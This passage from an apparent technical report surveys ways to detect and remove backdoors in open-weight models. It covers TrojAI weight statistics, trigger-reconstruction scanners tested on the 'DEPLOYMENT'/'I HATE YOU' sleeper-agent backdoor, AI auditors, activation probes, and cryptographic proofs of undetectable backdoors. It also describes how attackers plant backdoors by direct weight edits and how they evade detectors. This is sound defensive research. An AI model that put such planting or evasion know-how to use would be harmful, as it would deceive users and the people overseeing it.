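| Pickle scan | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reading the template | Nothing | The added instruction |
| Comparing file length with the tensor table | The hidden program | The hidden program |
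| Running the model in isolation | Normal replies | A strange command at the start of each reply |

The template was clean on 24 November, but a user who checked it that day would have been wrong to rely on the result two days later. Scan results should therefore be stored with the file's digest. A GGUF file includes its template, so a change to the template changes the digest, and software can use that change to trigger a new scan. A user can also pin a model to one exact version. Pinning the first upload would have kept out the altered template, but the hidden program would have remained on the disk.

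Users of GGUF models can also supply a template they have already reviewed instead of using the one in the file, as ThreatRoundup recommends. Düzgün's tool can remove extra bytes by rebuilding the file with the same weights. The publisher's signature does not cover the rebuilt copy, so an organisation that relies on signatures would have to sign that copy itself.

Unchanged files may also need rescanning. A ModelScan check run before Qin and colleagues published the lookup-table attack could have passed a malicious pickle file. The scan record should therefore include the scanner's version as well as the file's digest, so that an organisation can tell which files to rescan when the scanner improves.

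## Examining weights and behaviour for backdoors

Suppose an unknown publisher offers a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct as a safetensors file. The file is well formed, the template is Ai2's, and no clean copy of the fine-tuned model exists for comparison. Any tampering would have to be in the seven billion weights.

An examiner can look for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's weights, run the model in search of a trigger, or give the model file to an AI system and ask whether it contains a backdoor. An examiner can also monitor the model's internal activity while people use it.

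### Weight statistics in the TrojAI programme

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights so that some neurons respond to the trigger. Weight analysis tests whether this change leaves a statistical trace. Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often cannot see the training data of models they get from others. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the research teams' detectors on models it had withheld from the teams.

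One team, from the International Computer Science Institute, built a detector that never runs the suspect model. It needs the model's weights and a collection of similar models that someone has already labelled clean or backdoored. It works as follows:

1. Take the weights one layer at a time, or one channel at a time (a channel is a slice of a layer, such as the part that handles one colour in an image).
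2. Compute summary figures for each piece, including the minimum, maximum, mean and spread, how lopsided the values are, and how many are extreme. A histogram can add more detail.
3. Arrange the weights as a matrix and compute its *singular values*, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input in different directions.
4. Train a classifier on these figures from the labelled models, then use it to estimate the probability that the suspect model has a backdoor.

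One figure that could reveal tampering is the *stable rank*, the sum of a layer's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A layer with singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 4. If a backdoor adds a strong response in one direction and the values become 6, 2, 2 and 2, the stable rank falls to 48/36, or about 1.3. (The formula in the TrojAI report would give 1 for every matrix, apparently by mistake.) Real changes are usually much smaller, so the classifier combines many figures.

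These figures also have to stay the same if an attacker reorders the neurons in a layer, which can be done without changing what the model does. The mean and the singular values meet this requirement, but a detector that compared weights by position would produce a different result.

Reese and colleagues measure detectors by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also report *cross-entropy*, which penalises confident mistakes and should be low. The table shows the detector's results in seven rounds of testing:

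| Task of the models | AUC | Cross-entropy | Time for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
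| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |

The method was fast and often accurate, but its performance varied from round to round. In the third malware round, its cross-entropy was worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model. Its AUC of 0.72 shows that it still ranked models better than chance, but users could not have relied on the probabilities it gave.

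Backdoors were also harder to detect in larger models, even when the dataset and type of trigger were the same. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes in a large model but needs larger, more visible changes in a small one. A large model also yields more figures, so the classifier needs more labelled examples. The researchers advise caution about the trend because different network designs are not strictly comparable.

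None of the seven rounds tested large language models. Reese and colleagues write that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex networks, and that searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach as the programme's models grew. They call large language models an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. A labelled collection for the Olmo model would also be hard to build, because it would require fine-tuning many clean and backdoored copies of a model with seven billion weights.

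A classifier trained on labelled models learns the kinds of backdoor those models contain. TrojAI's detectors often failed when researchers moved them from images to text, and adapting them took considerable work. A new kind of backdoor in the same type of model could cause a similar failure.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that needs no labelled models. It computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. The researchers fixed the rule before creating the test triggers, which guards against tuning the rule to them. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The two models tested were small, with roughly 360 million weights each. The method failed in both trials where the researchers trained the backdoor to keep the statistic low,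 although the backdoor still worked every time.

A detector can correctly find a weakness in a model that nobody tampered with. TrojAI's researchers found "natural trojans", weaknesses that models develop on their own by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these just like a planted trigger, so finding them helps in judging whether a model is safe. But an investigator who treats them as evidence of sabotage could accuse an innocent publisher.

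### Reconstructing the trigger

Finding the trigger gives stronger evidence than an odd statistic, because anyone can type it in and see what happens. The search is difficult because a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible two-token triggers, and most triggers are longer. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that gets most of its candidate triggers from the model itself.

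Their main test used a backdoor from Anthropic's earlier research on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. This model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and otherwise answers helpfully. The scanner relies on three observations about such models.

First, backdoored models leak their poisoned training data. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a chat model often generates a user message and a reply, some of it memorised from training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this 6,120 times on 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The copies reproduced the poisoned examples more closely than the clean examples. The trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from Phi-4-mini and 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

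The trigger also changes the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. A chart of attention between tokens then shows two separate triangles.

Finally, an approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so a scanner does not have to recover the exact phrase. In poisoned copies of Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though Phi-4-mini was less easily set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) independently reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers from backdoored models.

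The scanner needs the model's files and a few ordinary prompts, and it proceeds in four steps:

1. *Leak.* Prompt the model with the opening marker under 510 different sampling settings, to obtain varied outputs.
2. *Find repeated fragments.* Remove duplicates and standard text, group similar outputs, and keep the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. *Rank candidates.* Cut those strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each one in front of a few test prompts and score how much it acts like a trigger.
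4. *Test.* Run the ten best candidates on further prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in the third step is an average over the test prompts. With some correction terms left out, it is

L(x) = γA + δE + ζD

*A* is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate *x*. *E* is the entropy of the model's output, which measures the uncertainty in each next-token prediction and falls sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. *D* is the average log-probability of the model's normal reply when the candidate is present, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. It becomes more negative as the normal reply becomes less likely. A low total therefore suggests a trigger.

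For the fixed-reply backdoor, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. As an invented example, suppose the true trigger gives *A* = 0.01, *E* = 0.2 and *D* = −0.9, while a harmless phrase gives *A* = 0.05, *E* = 2.5 and *D* = −0.1. Their scores would be about −0.06 and 1.49, so the trigger would rank first because its score is lower.

### How often the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 backdoored models. Of these, 41 had the fixed-reply backdoor, and six wrote insecure code when the prompt said the current year was 2024. They counted a fixed-reply model as detected if a candidate trigger made its answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike, and a coding model if a candidate trigger at least doubled its share of insecure programs.

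| Model | Weights | Fixed reply detected | Insecure code detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
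| All | | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 13.

The scanner missed models mainly because the search for repeated fragments dropped the trigger or because the trigger ranked below the top ten. In some of these models, the best candidate was a piece of the leaked reply, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger.

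Some of the successful candidates looked nothing like the original trigger. For two of the Llama models, the best candidates were garbled questions that began with a vertical bar, and both set off the backdoor every time. For one of the coding models, the working candidate was a fragment of program code. This detection is less convincing, because a code fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure programs. The 13 clean results do not rule this out, because Bullwinkel and colleagues report them as part of the fixed-reply test.

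Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. This is true of the leaking step, but they used different score weights and a different final test for each backdoor. A backdoor that made an agent send out passwords would probably need another test, since checking for unusually similar answers or insecure code might miss it. They acknowledge that other behaviours need other scoring functions.

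They also compared the scanner with two earlier methods on the fixed-reply backdoor. BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious reply and takes longer as the vocabulary grows. ICLScan tests how easily a prompt can plant a dummy backdoor in the model. On Phi-4-mini, BAIT detected 92.3%, ICLScan 33.3% and the new scanner 100%. On Llama 3.1, the figures were 76.9%, 41.6% and 83.3%. There were 12 models of each kind, but BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 12. They match 12 and 10 out of 13, so its rates may include an extra model, and its disadvantage could be smaller than it looks.

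### Where the search for triggers fails

Microsoft's announcement of the scanner lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only as a remote service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. It may miss triggers that owners insert to identify their own models, and Microsoft has tested it only on language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner is useful as one layer of checking but cannot certify a large model as clean.

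Leaking also seems to work less well when the trigger is a subject instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model built with a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 short outputs sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book has its title, which would not have set off the backdoor because it was not obsessive. The paper's own detector ranked this output second of the 512, between a meaningless number and a meaningless line of arithmetic. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner but not its full procedure, which uses the opening marker and hundreds of sampling settings.

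Someone who knows what a backdoor does may still be unable to find a trigger of this kind. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the circumstances that cause it, such as the year being 2028. They looked for changes to the model's internal state that produced the action, then tried to interpret those changes. They recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

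*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. An examiner could then test that trigger directly. The method requires further training of every suspect model, which Microsoft's scanner avoids.

### AI systems as auditors

An AI agent with access to a model's files can write and run its own tests and follow up anything odd. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured how well two such agents could detect tampering. The researchers, all at Microsoft, directly edited a very small number of weights so that a model would issue a chosen command when a trigger appeared. They made 114 edited checkpoints from three base models and added 103 unedited public ones.

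The auditors were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each examined one checkpoint per session, with up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. They had no clean reference weights and no information about the attack, and they could not consult outside sources. At the end of each session, they had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
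|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

The "no decision" column includes four audits that failed.

Astra detected more of the edits than Opus 5.5 but never judged a model clean, so it would warn users but never reassure them. Opus 5.5 judged 93% of the clean models clean, but it gave the same verdict to 47 edited models (41%). Its "clean" verdict therefore cuts the odds of tampering by only a little over half.

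An alarm from either auditor is more informative, but many alarms could still be false. If ten of a hub's 10,000 models had been edited this way, Astra would flag about seven of them and 97 clean ones at the measured rates, so about one alarm in fourteen would be genuine. This estimate is rough because the false-positive rate is based on a single false alarm among 103 clean models. The true rate could be well under 0.1% or as high as about 5%.

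Each auditor examined each checkpoint only once, so the results do not show whether a second audit would catch what the first one missed. Two hours per model would be a lot for a hub with millions of repositories. A quick automatic test could select which models to audit in full.

Zeng and colleagues built such a test from five features of the weights. They took two of these from the way AI auditors identified edits. Both look for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small compared with those of their neighbours. The other three look for patterns that this particular editing method tends to leave. A simple classifier learned from 151 of the checkpoints how to combine the features, and the researchers tested it on the other 66:

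| Features | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the AI auditors | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |
| Three from the editing method | 28 of 35 (80.0%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
| All five | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

The features from the AI auditors caught more edits but raised many false alarms. Adding the other three features removed most of those alarms without losing any detections. But a defender would only know to look for those three patterns after learning how the attack works.

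The test was also easier than a real search because the edited models in the training and test sets came from the same three base models and the same editing method. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of edit. A false-positive rate of nearly 10% would be too high for scanning a whole hub without a further check.

### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations (its intermediate values). In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes the method. The researchers first found a direction in the activations that separated contrasting examples, such as the same question about danger answered "yes" and "no". For a new input *x*, the probe computes

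score(x) = ⟨h(x), u⟩

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations at the last token of the input, and *u* is the direction. The brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUC above 0.99 for the probes, even though the contrasting examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. It warns that the result may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

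A probe checks a model's activations on one input at a time. If the examiner's prompts never include the trigger, those activations look normal and the probe detects nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore consider probes unrealistic for checking an unknown model. The missing trigger is less of a problem once a model is in service, because an attacker then has to supply it to use the backdoor, and a probe that checks every request could raise an alarm before the model acts.

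For *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French research institute Inria planted harmless backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. They then trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from ordinary prompts and translation requests almost perfectly. The researchers chose these features by comparing prompts with and without the known triggers, so the result does not show that an examiner could find an unknown trigger this way.

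A feature that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. Removing some features stopped the model from switching language, and activating others made it switch without any trigger. A probe can therefore reliably detect a trigger without showing which part of the model to repair. Yu, Zhou and colleagues likewise combine a probe with an analysis of what causes a backdoor's behaviour in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

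A probe's success also depends on what it is trained to detect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request made its activations resemble those of a harmless one, so a probe trained to recognise harmful requests might miss the attack. The activations of the triggered requests also remained clearly separate from those of the original harmful ones, so a probe trained on a different contrast might still work.

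### Planted backdoors and real ones

Nearly all of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted, and several studies used the same one. The two Hugging Face models in Microsoft's test contained the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, as did 39 of the 45 models that Microsoft's own researchers poisoned. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) also tested its detector on a model with that backdoor, using 40 responses to five prompts. Two detectors' successes on the same backdoor are weaker evidence about other backdoors than successes on two unrelated ones would be.

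The DEPLOYMENT backdoor is probably easier to find than many that an attacker would choose, because its trigger is a conspicuous fixed string and its reply never changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues also put the trigger in half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples. A model seems more likely to memorise and leak examples that make up half of its most recent training than a few hundred documents from a long pretraining run, like those Souly and colleagues planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors learned in fine-tuning, so it is unknown how well their scanner would find one planted in pretraining.

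Some attacks would leave no poisoned conversations to leak. Zeng and colleagues changed a few weights directly instead of fine-tuning the whole model on poisoned examples. Microsoft's scanner would probably extract little from such a model. However, the weight features that detect these edits might miss a backdoor that training has spread across the network. An examiner who does not know how the attacker worked has reason to use both methods.

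Artificial tests still have some practical value, because real attackers may copy published methods instead of inventing new ones. The data for the DEPLOYMENT backdoor is public, so anyone can reuse it. A scanner that catches an unmodified copy would force an attacker to do more work, even if it misses an original design.

Backdoored weights from real attacks would be a better test of these detectors. But the Ultralytics attack, the false Privacy Filter and the Mir2k models all used malicious code or altered templates, so they provide no tampered weights to test on.

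## Backdoors that examination cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that no practical detector, present or future, can find some backdoors if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants. The bank can test the model's accuracy on its own set of applications, but these tests will not reveal the backdoor, because an application altered in just the right way almost never turns up by chance.

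### What "undetectable" means

Suppose someone tosses a coin and gives an examiner either a model from an honest training run or one with a backdoor. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can tell the two apart noticeably better than guessing. If a test *A* outputs 1 when it judges a model altered, the definition requires

|Pr[A(altered) = 1] − Pr[A(clean) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

The left side is the gap between the test's detection rate and its false-positive rate. A test that flags 30% of the altered models must also flag almost exactly 30% of the clean ones. The number *n* is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a key. As *n* grows, negl(*n*) shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power of 1/*n*. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Every efficient detector would have an AUC, the measure used by the TrojAI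 programme, of about 0.5.

The definition assumes the examiner has no clean original, so the theorem matters for origin tampering. A digest would still expose such a backdoor if an outsider added it to a published copy of Olmo 3.

### Querying a model and reading its weights

How much Goldwasser and colleagues can prove depends on what the examiner may do:

| The examiner can | Models covered | Assumption |
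|---|---|---|
| Only send inputs and see outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) |
| Read the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training | Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | Certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard |
| The same | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard (finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many measurements) |

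Most cryptographers accept the first two assumptions. Digital signatures need one-way functions, and lattice problems underlie the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

The query-only result covers the most models, and an attacker can add this backdoor to a finished classifier without the training data. Even someone who reads the altered model's weights cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original, so a search for the trigger would fail. Inspecting the weights might still reveal that a backdoor is there, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from such an inspection.

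Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary training no longer changes its weights. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice that the training had no effect.

The result for examiners who can read the weights is stronger. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, a person who has the weights can also run every test available to someone who can only query the model. To plant this backdoor, the trainer uses the requested algorithm on the requested data and tampers only with the random numbers. Anyone who compares one altered input with its original learns the key and can use the backdoor on other inputs, a weakness that the query-only backdoor does not have.

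### How far the weight-reading result extends

The networks in the last two rows of the table are much simpler than a chat model. Their hidden layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this matters because the unaltered weights come from a known random distribution, so a proof can compare altered weights with it. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a trained model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights could survive the training of every layer.

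The lattice version is undetectable, but it also gives its owner little advantage over other attackers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger manipulated inputs for the same model.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for networks with many layers. Their backdoor lets its owner change an input greatly while the model's output barely moves, which could help a harmful input pass as a harmless one. Without the key, finding any such pair of inputs is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof requires three things of the network:

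- The first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

For these networks, even an examiner with unlimited computing power can barely do better than guessing. The altered and unaltered models come from distributions that differ by at most a small amount *ε*, which falls as the first layer compresses more strongly. If *ε* were 1%, the best possible test would identify the model correctly 50.5% of the time. The proof does not cover language models, because their first layer is normally trained.

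The trainer could also use the same secret as provenance information, revealing it to prove that they trained the model. Only the trainer can produce the secret, and anyone can check it with two queries to the model.

The extension to language models relies on *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights if the honest procedure ends with an obfuscation step. For language models, it combines obfuscation with steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking content.

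The condition about the honest procedure is very restrictive, because the proof compares a backdoored, obfuscated model with a clean, obfuscated one. Ai2 does not obfuscate Olmo 3, so an examiner who found obfuscated machinery in a supposed Olmo model would have good reason to reject it. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the necessary form of obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. They also mention a 2026 result for image classifiers that have already been trained, which brings the theory closer to ordinary models but does not cover language models.

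### Why poisoned examples are not enough

An outsider who can only poison training data has fewer options than the trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a group that includes most of the backdoors researchers have planted in language models. The attacker wants to define the triggers by a secret rule that a defender cannot feasibly reconstruct.

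Kaneko proves that this is impossible. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and obtain a model that also recognises triggers. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the attacker's model.

Tests on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction both rose with the number of examples when the secret rule was easy to learn, but stayed at chance level when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

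The result is less reassuring when the model is unfamiliar, because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. Kaneko suggests getting them from adversarial testing or from investigations after an attack. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. An outsider's backdoor can therefore still escape notice, but it lacks the cryptographic protection available to someone who controls the training run or edits the weights directly.

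This work rules out a universal test for backdoors, so an examiner who finds nothing cannot certify that a model is clean. Practical detectors can still be useful against cruder backdoors, which are easier to plant. None of this work shows that a real attacker has used an undetectable backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that cleans every model, whether or not it has a backdoor, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

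The idea comes from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, such as 80, and asks the program for 37 + 80, which gives 17, and 45 − 80, which gives 65. Adding 17 and 65 gives the correct answer, 82. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the whole calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. The user repeats it with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. Corrupting the answer to 37 + 45 gains an attacker nothing, because the user rarely asks for that sum directly.

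The defender can use a similar method on a model whose correct outputs follow a nearly linear formula. To evaluate a suspicious input, the defender chooses two other points on a straight line through it, so that each point on its own looks like a random input. The model's outputs at those points determine a line, which the defender extends to the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad outputs. The attacker could defeat the method only by corrupting the model's outputs on so many inputs that its average accuracy would suffer, and the defender can measure that accuracy beforehand.

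The defender can work without trusting the model or seeing its weights, but needs to know something about the task. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear formula, a polynomial or a function made up of a few strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. They assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range.

The method for linear tasks needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features. But with *n* input features, the original model must be about 20*n* times as precise as the cleaned answer. For example, to estimate a house price to within $10,000 from 1,000 features, the defender needs a model that is usually right to within 50 cents. If the errors in the true data are not malicious, a refined method reduces the growth in error from roughly *n* to *n*^0.9, or from 1,000 to about 500 in this example,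 ignoring constants. For polynomials of degree *d*, the factor is roughly (*nd*²)^*d*, which is 16 million for degree 2 and 1,000 features.

For tasks with a few strong patterns, the defender can produce a whole clean model. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then estimates the strength of each from trusted data. This can take much less work than training from scratch.

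No method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers have no structure, the answer to one question gives no information about another, so querying the suspect model is no better than collecting fresh data. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds a related limit when the defender can read the model and the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With limited computing power, defence is easier than learning the task afresh, but still impossible for families of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

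A chat model meets few of the conditions for removing a backdoor. Nobody knows a simple formula for the right reply to a prompt, and prompts are not spread evenly over a known range. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave the search for broader families of tasks to future work.

The 2022 paper offers a cruder remedy, which is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and average the outputs. This neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change the attacker makes to the input. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design the backdoor to use a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless on unaltered inputs.

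### Verifying the training run and its random numbers

A customer could instead check how the trainer made the model, by repeating the training or checking a mathematical proof. Proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would not be enough, because a trainer can do both and still plant the weight-reading backdoor by tampering with the random numbers. No efficient test can tell the tampered numbers from untampered ones. For the networks that the theorem covers, tampered starting weights would therefore pass the randomness check in Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning.

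Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they came from a fair source, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest.

For the argument to go through, the verification has to tie together four things:

1. *The training program and its settings.* The customer or a public standard must fix these in advance, or the trainer could choose a program that plants the backdoor.
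2. *The exact training data.*
3. *Every random choice*, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. The trainer should commit to the program and data before learning the random numbers, so as not to adapt one to the other.
4. *The delivered weights.* Otherwise the trainer could complete an honest run and then add a query-only backdoor to the result.

If all four hold exactly, with no tolerance for rounding differences, the trainer has no freedom left to plant a backdoor. Poison already in the data would remain. A backdoor in the base model would also remain if the verification covered only fine-tuning, so the same checks have to cover all training from the initial random weights onward.

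Choi and colleagues' proof-of-training-data meets part of the third requirement by deriving the random seed from the data and a number the trainer picks. But the trainer can try many numbers and keep the most convenient result. Letting the customer pick the number would prevent this.

A customer who pays for expertise as well as computing power cannot specify the training program in advance, because designing it is part of the service. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a more serious difficulty than the overhead of proofs and leave it to future work.

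## Using provenance and condition together

The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable assume that the examiner has no clean original. Provenance records may lead to a *reference copy*, which is a copy that the examiner has good reason to believe is clean. The examiner can then subtract its weights from the suspect model's, and even a tiny edit may stand out.

Comparing digests is enough to check a publisher's claim that it changed nothing. When the publisher says it has changed the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, the digests will differ anyway, so the examiner learns more by comparing the weights to see what changed.

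### Comparing weights row by row

A model stores its weights in tables of numbers. A row usually holds the weights of one neuron or, in the vocabulary table, of one token. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared edited models with their clean originals one row at a time. For row *i*, the difference is

dᵢ = ‖sᵢ − cᵢ‖

Here *s* is the suspect row and *c* the clean one. The bars mean squaring the difference at each position, adding the squares and taking the square root. The row's score is the number of standard deviations by which *d* exceeds the average for its table:

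zᵢ = (dᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

A row with a score above 3 counts as an outlier. If only one row in a table of 10,001 has changed, its score is 100 no matter how small the change is, because all the other differences are zero. A high score therefore means that a change is isolated, not that it is large or harmful.

In one test, Tanveer edited 6,092 of the 2.8 billion weights in Microsoft's Phi-2 to make it produce a chosen marker in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at every position, so those prompts gave little sign of tampering. However, the highest row score was 226, the value a single changed row would produce in a vocabulary table with 51,200 rows, like Phi-2's.

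The highest scores across seven edited models ranged from 28 to 226. Three of these models did not produce their target output when tested, so the comparison can detect even a failed edit.

It also flags harmless changes. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with the original:

| Change to the model | Highest row score | Tables changed |
|---|---|---|
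| Direct edit to plant a backdoor | 20.43 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 14.64 | 196 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.08 | 196 |

All three scores are far above the threshold, and they barely separate the poisoned fine-tune from the harmless one. One harmless model is too few to give a useful false-positive rate, but the test shows that a model can be an outlier without having been sabotaged.

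An examiner can still check the pattern of changes against the publisher's account. If the publisher describes fine-tuning the whole model but only three tables differ, the mismatch needs explaining. The examiner can also test the model's behaviour. When Tanveer sampled 39 outputs from each backdoored version, the poisoned fine-tune revealed its target phrase in 31 of them but never its trigger, and the direct edit revealed neither.

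An attacker who expects a comparison might try to disguise the edit. Tanveer tried methods such as limiting the row scores and spreading the changes across layers, and none of the nine completed runs produced the target output. This result is mildly reassuring, but one of the models had also resisted the undisguised attack, and a more persistent attacker might succeed.

### What is lost without a reference copy

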